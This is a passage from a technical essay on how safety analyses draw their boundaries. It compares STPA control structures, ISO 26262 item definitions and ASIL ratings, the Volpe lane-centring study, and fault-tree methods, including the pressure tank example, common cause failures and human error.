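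The reply works fairly well for the limit of resolution. Leveson and Thomas continue refining ["until the hazards have all been adequately analyzed and handled in the design"]. "Adequately" is vague, but their examples are more helpful. They tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", because it doesn't give enough information to choose a safeguard. In one scenario, the BSCU fails to brake because it never receives the signal that the aircraft has touched down. The analyst still has to ask why, because different causes call for different remedies. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway, a filter may be delaying the wheel speed signal, or a sensor may have failed.

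A workable rule would be to keep refining until the team can choose a safeguard, and to stop when more detail wouldn't change the choice. This wording isn't the handbook's, but the rule fits the handbook's approach. It would also explain why the scenario can end with "failure of wheel speed sensors" without going into the sensors' electronics. A designer who adds a different kind of sensor as a backup may not need to know which part of the first one broke.

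Refining the diagram helps much less with its outer edge, because refinement adds detail only to boxes that are already there. Leveson and Thomas say that a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't provide it, provides it when it shouldn't, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. They call these four categories "provably complete". Even if they are, the proof covers only the control actions on the diagram, which may leave out some that matter.

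For the rental cars that disabled themselves on a ferry, a diagram with just the anti-theft device and the car would include the command "disable the car". An analyst would have to ask when this command could cause a loss, but would find the ferry case only if someone on the team thought of towing and then of ferries. STPA makes this more likely by requiring the team to consider the context of every command, though it doesn't guarantee that they will widen the diagram far enough.

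STPA includes other checks for a diagram that is too small. Conflicting commands from two controllers, as at Überlingen, may mean that the diagram lacks a controller above them. If an unsafe command doesn't lead to any hazard on the list, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether a hazard is missing. All these checks start from something already on the diagram, so they are least likely to help when an entire part of the problem is absent.

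How much the first diagram includes depends heavily on who draws it, so inviting different people could produce a different boundary. When a manufacturer tried STPA on an automated production process, an eight-person team from engineering, operations, maintenance and integration drew the first version together so that it would include all the major components. The facilitator then met experts individually or in small groups to add detail. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, since people with different viewpoints can cover more of the system together, and a few specialists can then fill in the detail. The whole analysis took about 300 person-hours over three weeks.

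SAE International has published two documents on STPA. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), or J3187, covers how to apply the method. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), or J3307, sets out what an evaluation requires, including its steps and deliverables. Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) lists an appendix to J3307 on applying the steps at different levels of abstraction. The published scope statements of the two documents don't specify how high the diagram should go or a depth at which every analysis should stop. A single depth would make little sense for documents meant for every industry. Vernacchia, who chairs the task force behind J3307, includes online maps among its applications, where the controlled process is data and there may be no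 physical machine at the bottom of the diagram.

Even experienced engineers can find the diagram difficult. Yang devoted a paper to building a control structure for a car's highway pilot, an automated driving feature, and left the safety analysis for a later paper. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project whose highly educated and experienced engineers had applied STPA to an information system for several years without producing the expected results. The auditors compared the project's work, including its control structures, hazards and scenarios, with J3307 and found clear gaps.

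Auditors can check a team's work against a standard, but a team can produce every required document and still draw too small a diagram. Leveson and Thomas advise recording important assumptions alongside the control structure. For the diagram's outer edge, these assumptions should include which controllers the team considered and left out, and why. A reviewer who knows about ferries could then object to an omission.

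## The item definition in ISO 26262

In STPA, whoever draws the diagram judges where its outer edge should be. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, instead requires a written description of the boundary before the search for hazards begins. Whatever is inside the boundary is called the item, which is a system or combination of systems that provides all or part of a function of the whole vehicle. Keeping a car in its lane is such a function, but converting a camera's signal from one format to another is not.

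### What the definition contains

Part 3 of the 2018 edition covers the concept phase, when a team knows what it wants to build but may not have designed it yet. The team starts by writing the item definition, which describes the item's functions, elements, interfaces with the rest of the vehicle, and operating conditions. It also records what the item needs from other items, what they need from it, and how the team expects the item to affect the vehicle.

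An item definition includes assumptions about other systems as well as a list of the item's parts. A lane-keeping function, for example, works only if the steering system carries out its commands. If the team leaves the steering outside the item, the definition should state what the team expects the steering to do, so that somebody else can check whether it does.

The standard gives little guidance on where an item should end. Judging by ISO's published contents list for Part 3, the clause on item definition takes up about one page, while hazard analysis and risk assessment take up about seven. The terminology does imply a minimum size for an item. According to ISO's guideline to the first edition, a system involves at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which carries out the controller's commands. A control unit alone is therefore only an element of an item.

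The guideline also explains why the analysis starts from a function. IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts, was written for equipment such as an industrial plant, to which engineers add safety functions, sometimes in a separate protection system. In a car, engineers can't always separate safety functions from ordinary controls, because the car's safety depends on how those controls behave.

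The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 applies until a new edition, now in preparation, is published. The German standards institute DIN lists the next Part 3 on its project page *Road vehicles* as a working draft, begun in October 2024 and titled "Product development at the item level". Other parts are further along. ISO is due to open a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 5, which covers hardware, on 14 October 2026. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL Solutions didn't expect publication before 2027.

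### Which hazards are in scope

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions of safety-related electrical or electronic systems, including hazards from interactions between these systems. It excludes fire, electric shock, smoke, radiation, corrosion and similar hazards unless such a malfunction directly causes them. For example, a fire is in scope if a malfunctioning charging controller starts it by overheating the battery, but not if a worn-through fuel hose causes it.

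The standard also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it. STPA doesn't make this distinction.

ISO 26262 sorts hazards by cause, so the same event can be in or out of scope. Suppose a car drifts out of its lane because its camera didn't detect the markings. The standard applies if a circuit in the camera failed, but not if low sun dazzled a working camera, although the people in the car are in just as much danger.

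### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like the dazzled camera under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). These hazards arise because the specification is incomplete, because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation, or because people misuse the system in ways its developers could have foreseen. Analysts look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They also sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to handle, and developers have to look for them through testing and experience on the road.

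Together, the two standards cover much more than ISO 26262 alone, but somebody has to assign each problem to one of them. A camera whose lens slowly clouds over could count as a worn part or as a sensor with a known weakness. If a different team works on each standard, each could assume the other is dealing with it.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and traffic. Specifying the domain narrows the environment the developers have to consider, but it doesn't keep the car inside the domain. A system designed for dry motorways can still run into a snow shower, so something has to detect that the car is leaving its domain and then hand over control or stop the car. If the system is meant to do this itself, the item definition should list it as a function.

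### The Volpe Center's lane-centring study

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) shows how these choices work in practice. It follows the concept phase of the standard's first edition. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, carried out the analysis, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published it.

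The lane-keeping system is generic rather than any manufacturer's design. Sensors detect the lane markings, and a control module calculates a reference path, which may run closer to the inside marking in a bend. The module compares the car's position and heading with this path and requests a steering correction. Future designs may also use the brakes or an active differential, which can turn the car by sending different amounts of power to different wheels.

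The study lists what is in scope and what is out. In several places, the line runs between things that are close together:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| The lane sensors and their electronics | Sensors that work but misread the road, for example in poor light |
| Requests that arrive from other vehicle systems | Faults inside those systems that make the requests wrong |
| The interfaces with the steering, brakes and active differential | Faults inside them that affect how they carry out a command |

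The scope includes the driver, the switches, the displays and any sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention, but excludes fire and improper maintenance.

Other Volpe reports cover some of the exclusions. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) examines hazards that a highway driving system can cause without a fault. The steering and brakes have their own functional safety reports, but the active differential has none because the project left it out altogether. A reader who saw only the lane-centring scope might assume that somebody had analysed everything it excludes.

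The block diagram shows the neighbouring vehicle systems in grey. The analysts treat them as black boxes and assume they work properly. They also state their other assumptions and explain what to do if one is false. For instance, they assume the brake control module supplies the vehicle's speed. If another component supplies it, the requirements about speed apply to that component. If the design uses individual wheel speeds, the requirements need to be rewritten. This is good practice, because a later user can see which results depend on which assumption.

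### What the two hazard analyses found

The team first carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts ask how each function could deviate from what the designers intended. They listed 24 functions and applied seven guidewords: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. For example, one function calculates the correction needed to return to the reference path. Under "incorrect direction", the correction is the right size but steers the car the wrong way, and under "locked function", it stays the same wherever the car is.

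This produced 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a vehicle-level hazard. Becker and colleagues note that the list isn't exhaustive and depends on the item definition, the interpretation of the guidewords and the analysts' judgement. Analysts don't apply guidewords to functions missing from the item definition.

The team also used STPA, with a vehicle crash as the only loss. In the control structure, the control module can command a change in the car's lateral position, engage the lane-centring system, or disengage or suspend it. The driver can switch the system on, switch it off, or resume steering. For each of these six control actions, the team listed the relevant circumstances, such as whether the driver is engaged in driving or whether another vehicle system is requesting a different movement, and then identified when the action could be unsafe. Merging overlapping cases left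 48 unsafe control actions.

The control structure shows the low-voltage power supply only as an effect of the driver turning the ignition key. The analysts examined it in detail later, when they looked for causes. A reader who relied on the diagram alone could easily underestimate how much depends on the power supply.

HAZOP identified five hazards and STPA six. The team merged them into five:

- The system steers too little, so the car leaves its lane or the road.
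- The system steers too much, with the same result.
- The system disengages without warning.
- Control passes improperly between the driver and the system.
- The system interferes with other vehicle systems.

The additional hazard from STPA was that neither the driver nor the car is controlling the lateral position. The analysts classified it as an "improper transition" of control. It fits there, but the original wording describes the dangerous state more directly, and "improper transition" could make a reader think only of the moment of handover.

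The two lists are so similar partly because both methods started from the same scope. The analysts based STPA's preliminary hazards on engineering experience and the literature, and they looked only for malfunctions. STPA could have covered a working camera that misreads the road, but the scope excluded it. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, and it isn't a controlled comparison of the methods.

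### Causes from the other side of the boundary

The search for causes went beyond the lane-centring system. In an FMEA of the system's functions, the team found 211 potential faults. The entries for neighbouring systems add up to 109, slightly more than half. The steering, the brakes, the active differential and the group of other vehicle systems have one fault each, as one would expect of black boxes. The yaw rate sensor, which measures how fast the car is turning, has 21. The boundary thus affected how closely the team examined each part, but parts outside it didn't always get less attention.

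The team wasn't entirely consistent about what was outside the item. The scope list includes the instrument panel display, but the FMEA lists it as a neighbouring system. This does little harm here, since the FMEA covers the display anyway. It would matter if two companies used these documents to divide up the work.

STPA's search for causes produced 1,005 entries. Of these, 312 were external disturbances and 289 were hazardous interactions with other components in the vehicle. An analysis that ignored everything beyond the boundary would have missed both groups, about 60% of the total. For example, electromagnetic interference from another component could corrupt the speed signal and make the control module steer too much. The number of entries doesn't measure how likely these causes are, since the analysts applied the same guidewords to many components and connections.

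### Severity, exposure and controllability

After a team identifies its hazards, ISO 26262 requires it to rate how strictly it must guard against each one. The rating is called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) and runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. A hazard that needs only ordinary quality management gets the label QM.

To find the level, the team combines the hazard with a driving situation. ISO's guideline gives the example of a vehicle that makes sudden jerky movements as it starts to cross an intersection. The team then rates three things:

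- **Severity** is how badly people could be hurt, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation, from E1 for very low probability to E4 for high probability.
- **Controllability** is how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C1 for simply controllable to C3 for difficult or impossible to control.

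Each scale also has a zero class below these. The standard gives the result as a lookup table, but for classes 1 and above, adding the three numbers gives the same answer:

$$
S+E+C=\begin{cases}10 & \text{ASIL D}\\ 9 & \text{ASIL C}\\ 8 & \text{ASIL B}\\ 7 & \text{ASIL A}\\ 6\text{ or less} & \text{QM}\end{cases}
$$

In one of the Volpe examples, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the lane-centring system steers too little, and the car hits a rigid obstruction beside the road. The injuries could be fatal (S3), cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions (E4), and the driver isn't engaged and can't easily recover (C3). The three numbers add up to 10, so the rating is ASIL D. If the same crash were possible only in a situation with very low probability (E1), the sum would be 7 and the rating ASIL A, even though the injuries would be just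 as severe.

The standard therefore draws a narrow boundary for causes and a much wider one for consequences. The cause must be a malfunction of the electronics, but the rating accounts for other vehicles, pedestrians, roads and human reactions. The rating also depends on predictions of how rare a situation is, since rarity can lower the requirements. STPA's worst-case rule is meant to avoid such predictions.

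The result also depends on which situations the team thinks to rate. The Volpe analysts used 48, based on vehicle speed, road type, whether the driver was carrying out a manoeuvre, and whether pedestrians were present. They followed industry practice, but these variables don't cover weather, darkness or slippery surfaces. Under the standard, a hazard gets its highest rating across all situations, so this omission can't affect a hazard already rated ASIL D. It could affect one with a lower rating, because a driver who can easily correct a drift on a dry road might not manage it on ice.

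### When no driver can respond

Controllability usually depends on a driver who can take over. SAE International's scale of driving automation describes how far it is reasonable to rely on that driver. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver has to watch the road. A Level 3 driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving under certain conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle does so under all conditions.

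Becker and colleagues doubt that Level 2 drivers always watch the road as they should, because several reports described possible misuse despite warnings in the owner's manual. They cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning sound or vibration. Other studies suggest that drivers may need around 10 seconds to turn their attention back to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and nearly 280 metres in 10 seconds.

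The team therefore rated Level 2 twice, once for designs that keep the driver engaged and once for designs that allow the driver to stop paying attention. Four of the five hazards get ASIL B with an engaged driver, as they do at Level 1, and ASIL D without one. The electronics are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the analysts expect the driver to do. With severity and exposure at their highest, a change from C1 to C3 would raise the rating from ASIL B to ASIL D.

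The remaining hazard, steering too much, gets ASIL D at every level of automation. The team didn't assume any limit on the system's steering torque when it described this hazard. Some designs do limit the torque, for example to 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower the system. But the limit can also prevent the system from following tighter bends, which shrinks its operational design domain.

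Some Level 4 and 5 vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for such vehicles. They chose C3, partly because no rule requires the vehicle to have another system that could intervene. This seems right for a lane-centring failure at speed. The standard's definition of controllability also includes passengers and people near the vehicle, but it would be unwise to rely on pedestrians to avoid a collision.

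Removing the driver affects the design as well as the rating. After a fault, lane centring can switch off and return control to an attentive driver, but without one the car may have to keep steering itself, which usually requires backup components. Backups inside the lane-centring system aren't enough if its commands go only through the steering system, because a single electronic fault in the steering system could still leave the car unable to steer itself. The analysis therefore leads to requirements for the steering system, even though that system was outside its scope.

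The definition of the hazards may also have to change, because control can't pass improperly between the car and a driver if the car has no driver. The Volpe team still kept the driver in its analysis at all levels. It suggested that some of the requirements might apply to a supervisory controller instead, but said such a controller would need its own analysis. Replacing "driver" with "computer" in the report wouldn't be enough, since a computer can fail in ways that a person doesn't.

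### Measures outside the item

An external measure is separate from an item but reduces the risk the item creates. One example is a containment structure around an industrial plant. A crash barrier can also reduce the risk from a car that leaves its lane, and one vehicle system can act as an external measure for another.

Becker and colleagues describe how the choice of item can change a hazard's rating. If a fault in the brakes makes a car turn unexpectedly, the analyst may assume the steering works and the driver can use it to correct the turn. If a fault in the steering causes the same movement, the analyst has to allow for the steering being unavailable. The hazard may therefore have a lower ASIL when the brakes are the item than when the steering is.

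The Volpe team didn't count safeguards inside the item, such as redundant sensors, when it identified and rated the hazards. It considered them later, when deciding how to meet the requirements. This prevents a team from assuming that a safeguard works and then using the resulting low rating to justify building it less carefully. But it also means that the same device can lower a rating if it is outside the item and not if it is inside. A company could therefore lower a hazard's rating by redrawing the boundary to leave the device outside, without making the car any safer.

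External measures should therefore be independent of the item, and somebody has to check that they are. Analysts can reasonably assume that the steering works when they analyze the brakes, and that the brakes work when they analyze the steering. But if the two share a power supply, one electrical fault could invalidate both assumptions at once. Neither analysis would reveal this unless it covered the shared supply.

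### Components for an assumed vehicle

Suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements it will place on the component, then develops the component to meet those requirements. For example, a company that sells a lane camera might assume that the control module will stop using the camera's data within a certain time after the camera reports a fault. If a manufacturer's control module ignores the report, the car can be unsafe even though the camera meets its specification.

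Whoever puts the component into a vehicle has to compare the assumptions with the actual design. If they don't match, the engineers can change the component, change the vehicle, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

According to ISO's guideline, assessors can judge whether functional safety has been achieved only for the complete item. An assessment at a supplier's premises therefore has limited scope and feeds into a final assessment, normally done on the vehicle manufacturer's behalf. A development interface agreement between the two companies sets out which documents the supplier will provide and who will review them, giving them the kind of written boundary that the minesweeper's draftsmen lacked.

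The same function can present different hazards in a different vehicle. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* applied concepts from the second edition of ISO 26262 to driver assistance in a 40-foot city bus. Many of the basic hazards were the same as for other vehicles, but transit bus operations added hazards and safety measures. A supplier that had developed a lane-centring unit for cars would have to recheck the unit's assumptions before selling it for buses.

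## Outer boundary, level of detail and ignored events in fault trees

Unlike an item definition, which starts from a function, a fault tree starts from its top event. The choice of that event determines much of what the analysis will cover.

### The top event decides what belongs in the tree

As Vesely and colleagues explain, a fault tree includes only faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst finds credible. Their examples of top events include an airliner crash that kills several hundred people, a reactor's emergency spray failing to come on when needed, and a car not starting when the driver turns the key. The analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general, and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific.

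Gates connect the events in a tree. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur.

Stamatelatos and colleagues show how much a fault tree depends on its top event, using the example of a pipe that runs from a source through two valves to a receiver. If the top event is "no flow to the receiver", it occurs when the source supplies nothing or either valve blocks the flow. If the top event is "flow to the receiver when there should be none", it occurs only when the source supplies fluid and both valves let it through. Both trees cover the same equipment, but a valve stuck shut appears only in the first and a valve stuck open only in the second. An analyst who draws just one tree therefore misses one of these failures, even if the whole pipe is inside the boundary.

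The same is true of whole missions. For a spacecraft that brings samples back from Mars, the top event could be either that the mission fails or that the sample escapes its container. If the spacecraft never leaves Mars, the mission has failed, but the sample can't contaminate the Earth.

Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to define success first and derive the top event from it. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that at least two pumps fail to do so. They report that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, sometimes because they never checked it with the decision maker. Careful work further down the tree can't correct this mistake, because every branch follows from the top event.

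### The Department of Energy's list of boundary conditions

The US Department of Energy publishes *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004, reaffirmed October 2022) as guidance for contractors who run its chemical facilities. It tells fault tree analysts to define the top event and seven kinds of boundary condition before they draw the tree.

| Boundary condition | What the analyst specifies |
|---|---|
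| Physical boundaries | Which equipment, interfaces with other processes, and supporting utilities to include |
| Level of resolution | How finely to divide the equipment and its support systems |
| Initial equipment configuration | The state of each component at the start |
| Initial operating condition | How the process is running at the start |
| Unallowed events | Events that the analysis rules out, such as wiring failures in an instrument system |
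| Existing conditions | Events or conditions that the analysis treats as certain |
| Other assumptions | Anything else that matters, such as the process running at 100% of normal capacity |

The level of detail can vary within a fault tree. An analyst can divide the main equipment into components but treat a support system, such as a cooling loop, as a single part.

Unallowed events need the most care. According to DOE, an analyst can rule out an event because it is incredible or "for some other reason". A reviewer can dispute the claim that an event is incredible. But the other reason might be that the team ran out of time, in which case the event could be quite likely. The report should state the reason for ruling out each event.

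DOE says that unallowed events and existing conditions don't appear in the tree, although analysts have to consider their effects as they build it. Someone who sees only the diagram therefore can't tell that the analysts made these choices. But DOE's table of symbols includes a house shape for a condition assumed to exist as a boundary condition, so analysts can draw at least some of these events and conditions. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend always showing the interfaces and their assumed states on the tree. This seems better, because another analyst can later replace an assumption with a branch.

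A diamond marks a fault that the analyst has named but not traced further. Like an unallowed event, it can mean either that the fault hardly matters or that nobody had the information to pursue it.

None of these conditions helps an analyst find top events. DOE doesn't consider fault trees an efficient or practical way to identify hazards in most processes, and says that analysts mostly use them to examine events that another method has already identified. If that method missed a hazard, the hazard won't have a fault tree.

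### Primary, secondary and command faults

Analysts sort the faults of a component into three categories, and two of these bring in causes from outside it.

- **A primary fault** occurs in conditions that the component was designed for. For example, a tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a defective weld.
- **A secondary fault** occurs in conditions that the component was not designed for, as when the same tank bursts above its rated pressure.
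- **A command fault** occurs when a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, usually because of a wrong signal from something else.

Vesely and colleagues illustrate the last category with a drawbridge. One leaf suddenly rises a few feet because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge responded correctly to the command, so it hasn't failed, but the event is still a fault. They conclude that the attendant is part of the system.

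When a fault could lie in a single component, the analyst draws an OR gate below it and looks for primary, secondary and command faults. Looking for secondary faults adds environmental causes to the tree, such as heat, vibration or, for a spacecraft, a micrometeoroid impact. To find command faults, the analyst traces the signal upstream to its source, then to whatever controls that source, and so on to the system boundary.

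In another example from the 1981 handbook, a control box runs three motors for a 60-second test, and the top event is that a motor runs for too long. One contributing fault is that a relay stays closed after the 60 seconds, either because its contacts have jammed or because it is still receiving the signal that keeps it closed. Vesely and colleagues put the signal in a diamond and trace it no further, because its causes lie outside the system they defined. The tree shows that a wrong signal could contribute to the top event, but not what could produce one.

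This is reasonable if somebody else analyses the source of the signal. The handbook advises against splitting a control system between analyses, since interface problems often lie there. If a reactor spray system needs a signal to start, the spray analysts should leave a place in their fault tree for the control system, and one team should analyse that whole system and supply the result.

Secondary faults are easier to overlook. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that analysts may leave them out, tacitly assuming that everything operates within its design conditions. But those conditions come from a specification, which can be wrong. If engineers specify too low a pressure for a tank, it can burst in ordinary use, and the rupture would count as a secondary fault. Leaving out secondary faults therefore assumes that the specification covers every condition the equipment will meet in service.

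### The pressure tank

The 1981 handbook's best-known example is a tank that a pump fills from a reservoir. The pump takes 60 seconds to bring the tank up to pressure. A pressure switch then opens, causing relay K2 to open and cut power to the pump. An outlet valve drains the tank, the pressure switch closes, and the cycle repeats.

To start the system, an operator briefly presses a switch, S1. This closes another relay, K1, which holds itself closed and keeps the controls powered. As a backup, a timer opens K1 if the pressure switch hasn't opened after 60 seconds of pumping. This removes power from K2 and should stop the pump.

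The top event is "rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping". Vesely and colleagues set the limit of resolution at the components named in the circuit diagram. They assume that the reservoir is infinitely large and that, at the start, the tank is empty and the controls are switched off. They exclude plumbing and wiring failures and pursue only one secondary fault, the tank bursting because the pump has run for too long. They assume that the tank always bursts in that case, following what they call the "No Miracles" rule, which says that an analyst shouldn't count on lucky behaviour to interrupt a chain of faults.

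These choices lead to several different treatments of possible causes:

| Possible cause | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The pump runs for more than 60 seconds | Traced down to the switches, relays and timer |
| The tank wall fails from fatigue | Included as a basic event, with no further causes |
| Someone installed the wrong tank | Named, then cut off |
| Other conditions exceed the tank's limits | Named, then cut off |
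| Something keeps S1 pressed | Named, then cut off |
| A wire short-circuits | Excluded from the start |

The handbook then reduces the tree to primary failures. This removes the causes it had named but not traced further, so a reader of the smaller tree cannot tell that anyone considered a stuck thumb on the start switch.

To evaluate the tree, the analyst looks for minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event and contains nothing unnecessary. Let $T$ be a failure of the tank itself, $S$ a failure of the pressure switch and $R$ a failure of the timer relay, and let the other symbols stand for failures of the parts with those names. With a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and", the result is

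$$\text{rupture}=T+K2+S\cdot S1+S\cdot K1+S\cdot R.$$

K2 appears alone because the pressure switch and the timer both stop the pump through it, so neither can stop the pump if K2's contacts stick. If K2 works, the pump keeps running only if the pressure switch fails to open and a fault in S1, K1 or the timer relay lets power keep reaching the switch.

The handbook assigns probabilities of $5\times10^{-6}$ to the tank, $3\times10^{-5}$ to each of K1, K2 and S1, and $10^{-4}$ to each of the pressure switch and the timer relay. If the failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. Adding up the five cut sets gives

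$$5\times10^{-6}+3\times10^{-5}+10^{-4}\left(3\times10^{-5}+3\times10^{-5}+10^{-4}\right)\approx3.5\times10^{-5}.$$

The handbook gives $3.4\times10^{-5}$, which looks like an error, since its percentages of the total (86% for K2 and 14% for the tank) fit $3.5\times10^{-5}$ better.

The handbook reports that students were often given this tank as an exercise, and that their most common error was to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch. They missed K2 as a separate cause, although it accounts for 86% of the calculated probability. The handbook therefore insists on finding the immediate cause of each event, one small step at a time. An analyst who hurries can leave a cause out of the tree even when it is well inside the system boundary.

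Vesely and colleagues suggest replacing K2 with two relays "in parallel". For this to help, the relays' contacts would have to be in series, so that either could cut the power. With independent relays wired this way, the probability that both stick is about $10^{-9}$, and the calculated total falls to about $5\times10^{-6}$, nearly all of it from the tank. But the excluded wiring now matters more. Suppose a short circuit that bypasses both relays has a probability of $10^{-5}$ (an invented figure). The real probability of rupture would then be about three times the calculated one.

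The handbook's preferred improvement is a pressure relief valve on the tank. The valve would open at high pressure no matter what kept the pump running, so it would also protect against the short circuit. A safeguard placed this close to the top event can cover causes that the analyst never listed.

### How far down to go

Vesely and colleagues stop at whole relays and switches, although a relay's designer could draw another tree to explain why its contacts stick. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts go too deep more often than they stop too early. A valve can have over a hundred parts. If each appears separately in the tree, it is hard to see from the results that the valve is the problem, and failure data for such small parts are scarce or don't exist.

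They make an exception for dependencies. If two pumps share a power supply, the tree has to be detailed enough to show it, even if good data exist for each pump as a whole. Otherwise, the analyst would multiply the two pumps' failure probabilities as if they were independent. The limit of resolution can therefore affect the calculated risk.

### When ignored events dominate

Vesely and colleagues calculate what can happen when analysts improve only the part of a system that they have modelled. Suppose the events inside the boundary have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and a wider boundary would add events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Leaving these out does little harm at first, because the analyst reports $10^{-3}$ when the total is about $1.1\times10^{-3}$.

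The designers then add a backup, so that two independent failures must occur together. The modelled probability falls to $10^{-3}\times10^{-3}=10^{-6}$, but the ignored events still have a probability of $10^{-4}$. The total is now $1.01\times10^{-4}$, about a hundred times what the analyst reports. The backup has reduced the total probability by a factor of about 11, rather than the factor of 1,000 that the analyst reports.

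The handbook mentions calculated probabilities as low as $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-18}$, which it calls absurd. Such a number may be correct for the failures in the model, but it shows that if the system fails, it will almost certainly fail in a way the model leaves out.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let $M$ be the event that a modelled cause produces the top event, and $O$ the event that an omitted cause does. The top event occurs if either of these occurs, so

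$$P(\text{top})=P(M)+P(O)-P(M\text{ and }O)\le P(M)+P(O).$$

The total also can't be smaller than either part:

$$\max\{P(M),P(O)\}\le P(\text{top})\le P(M)+P(O).$$

Neither line requires the modelled and omitted causes to be independent. In the handbook's example, the total must lie between $10^{-4}$ and $1.01\times10^{-4}$, so more work on the modelled part could reduce it by at most 1%.

A fault tree gives only $P(M)$. If the tree and its data are right, that is a lower bound on the probability of the top event, but people usually want an upper bound. An analyst who has calculated $P(M)=10^{-6}$ and wants to claim that the top event has a probability of at most $10^{-5}$ also needs a reason to believe that everything omitted adds up to no more than $9\times10^{-6}$. That reason has to come from outside the tree, such as from operating experience or a separate study of what lies beyond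 the boundary.

Many omissions from fault trees are deliberate. The pressure tank analysts, for example, knew they had left out the wiring, and could have put a rough upper limit on how often it fails. They couldn't have done this for events they hadn't thought of.

### Redundant parts that fail together

The calculation above assumed that the backup fails independently. If it doesn't, $P(M)$ itself is wrong, even though every component is in the tree.

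Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components that each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw that the inspectors missed. The probability that a shared cause disables all of them is

$$10^{-3}\times10^{-2}=10^{-5},$$

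which is 10,000 times higher. Even if only 0.1% of failures had a shared cause, the result would be $10^{-6}$, still 1,000 times the independent figure. A fourth identical component would hardly change either number, because the shared cause would disable it too.

Several components can fail from one shared cause. For example, technicians may install valves backwards and nobody tests them afterwards, maintenance may leave several valves in the wrong position, or vibration or moisture may affect everything in one place. Engineers call these common cause failures. The usual remedy is to add a separate event to the tree for all the components failing from a common cause, with a probability estimated from data on similar equipment. If the tree already shows a particular cause, such as a shared power supply, the analyst shouldn't count it again in the added event.

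This event covers causes that the analyst hasn't identified individually, so it partly addresses the problem of omissions, but only for groups of components that the analyst has recognised as vulnerable. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend it for any set of identical active components, which are parts such as pumps and valves that change what the system is doing. An analyst might not include the event for two different devices in the same damp cabinet.

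### Human error

Human errors can appear in a fault tree as basic events, alongside equipment failures. For example, a valve may be closed because it has failed, because a test requires it, or because somebody made a mistake, such as closing it by accident during maintenance or not reopening it after the last test.

To include such an event in the calculation, the analyst needs a probability for it. Human reliability analysis is a group of methods for describing the errors that people could make and estimating how likely they are. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish five kinds of error:

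- mistakes during testing and maintenance
- actions that start an accident, such as causing a fire
- failures to carry out a procedure during an accident
- inappropriate actions that make the situation worse
- failures to detect a fault or recover from it

An error can be left out of the tree if a component's failure rate already includes its effects. For example, if a pump's failure rate includes breakdowns caused by poor maintenance, adding a separate maintenance error would count them twice. But the analyst should always show an error that can disable more than one component, and give it the same name wherever it appears in the tree. Suppose a technician miscalibrates three sensors in the same way, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the tree shows this as three unrelated mistakes, the calculated probability of losing all three sensors is one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000.

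Omitting inappropriate actions, also called errors of commission, leaves a more serious gap. Stamatelatos and colleagues wrote in 2002 that analysts generally leave them out because it is hard to limit the number of wrong things a person might do and to estimate how likely each one is. These difficulties are real, but they don't make such actions rare. The drawbridge attendant made this kind of error by raising the bridge at the wrong moment. In the bound, these errors belong to $P(O)$, and analysts who report a probability without them should state the omission.

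An analyst using STPA would at least consider the question, because the method requires asking when providing each command would be unsafe. STPA doesn't require a probability, so analysts can more easily include actions that nobody knows how to quantify.

### Five minutes of maintenance

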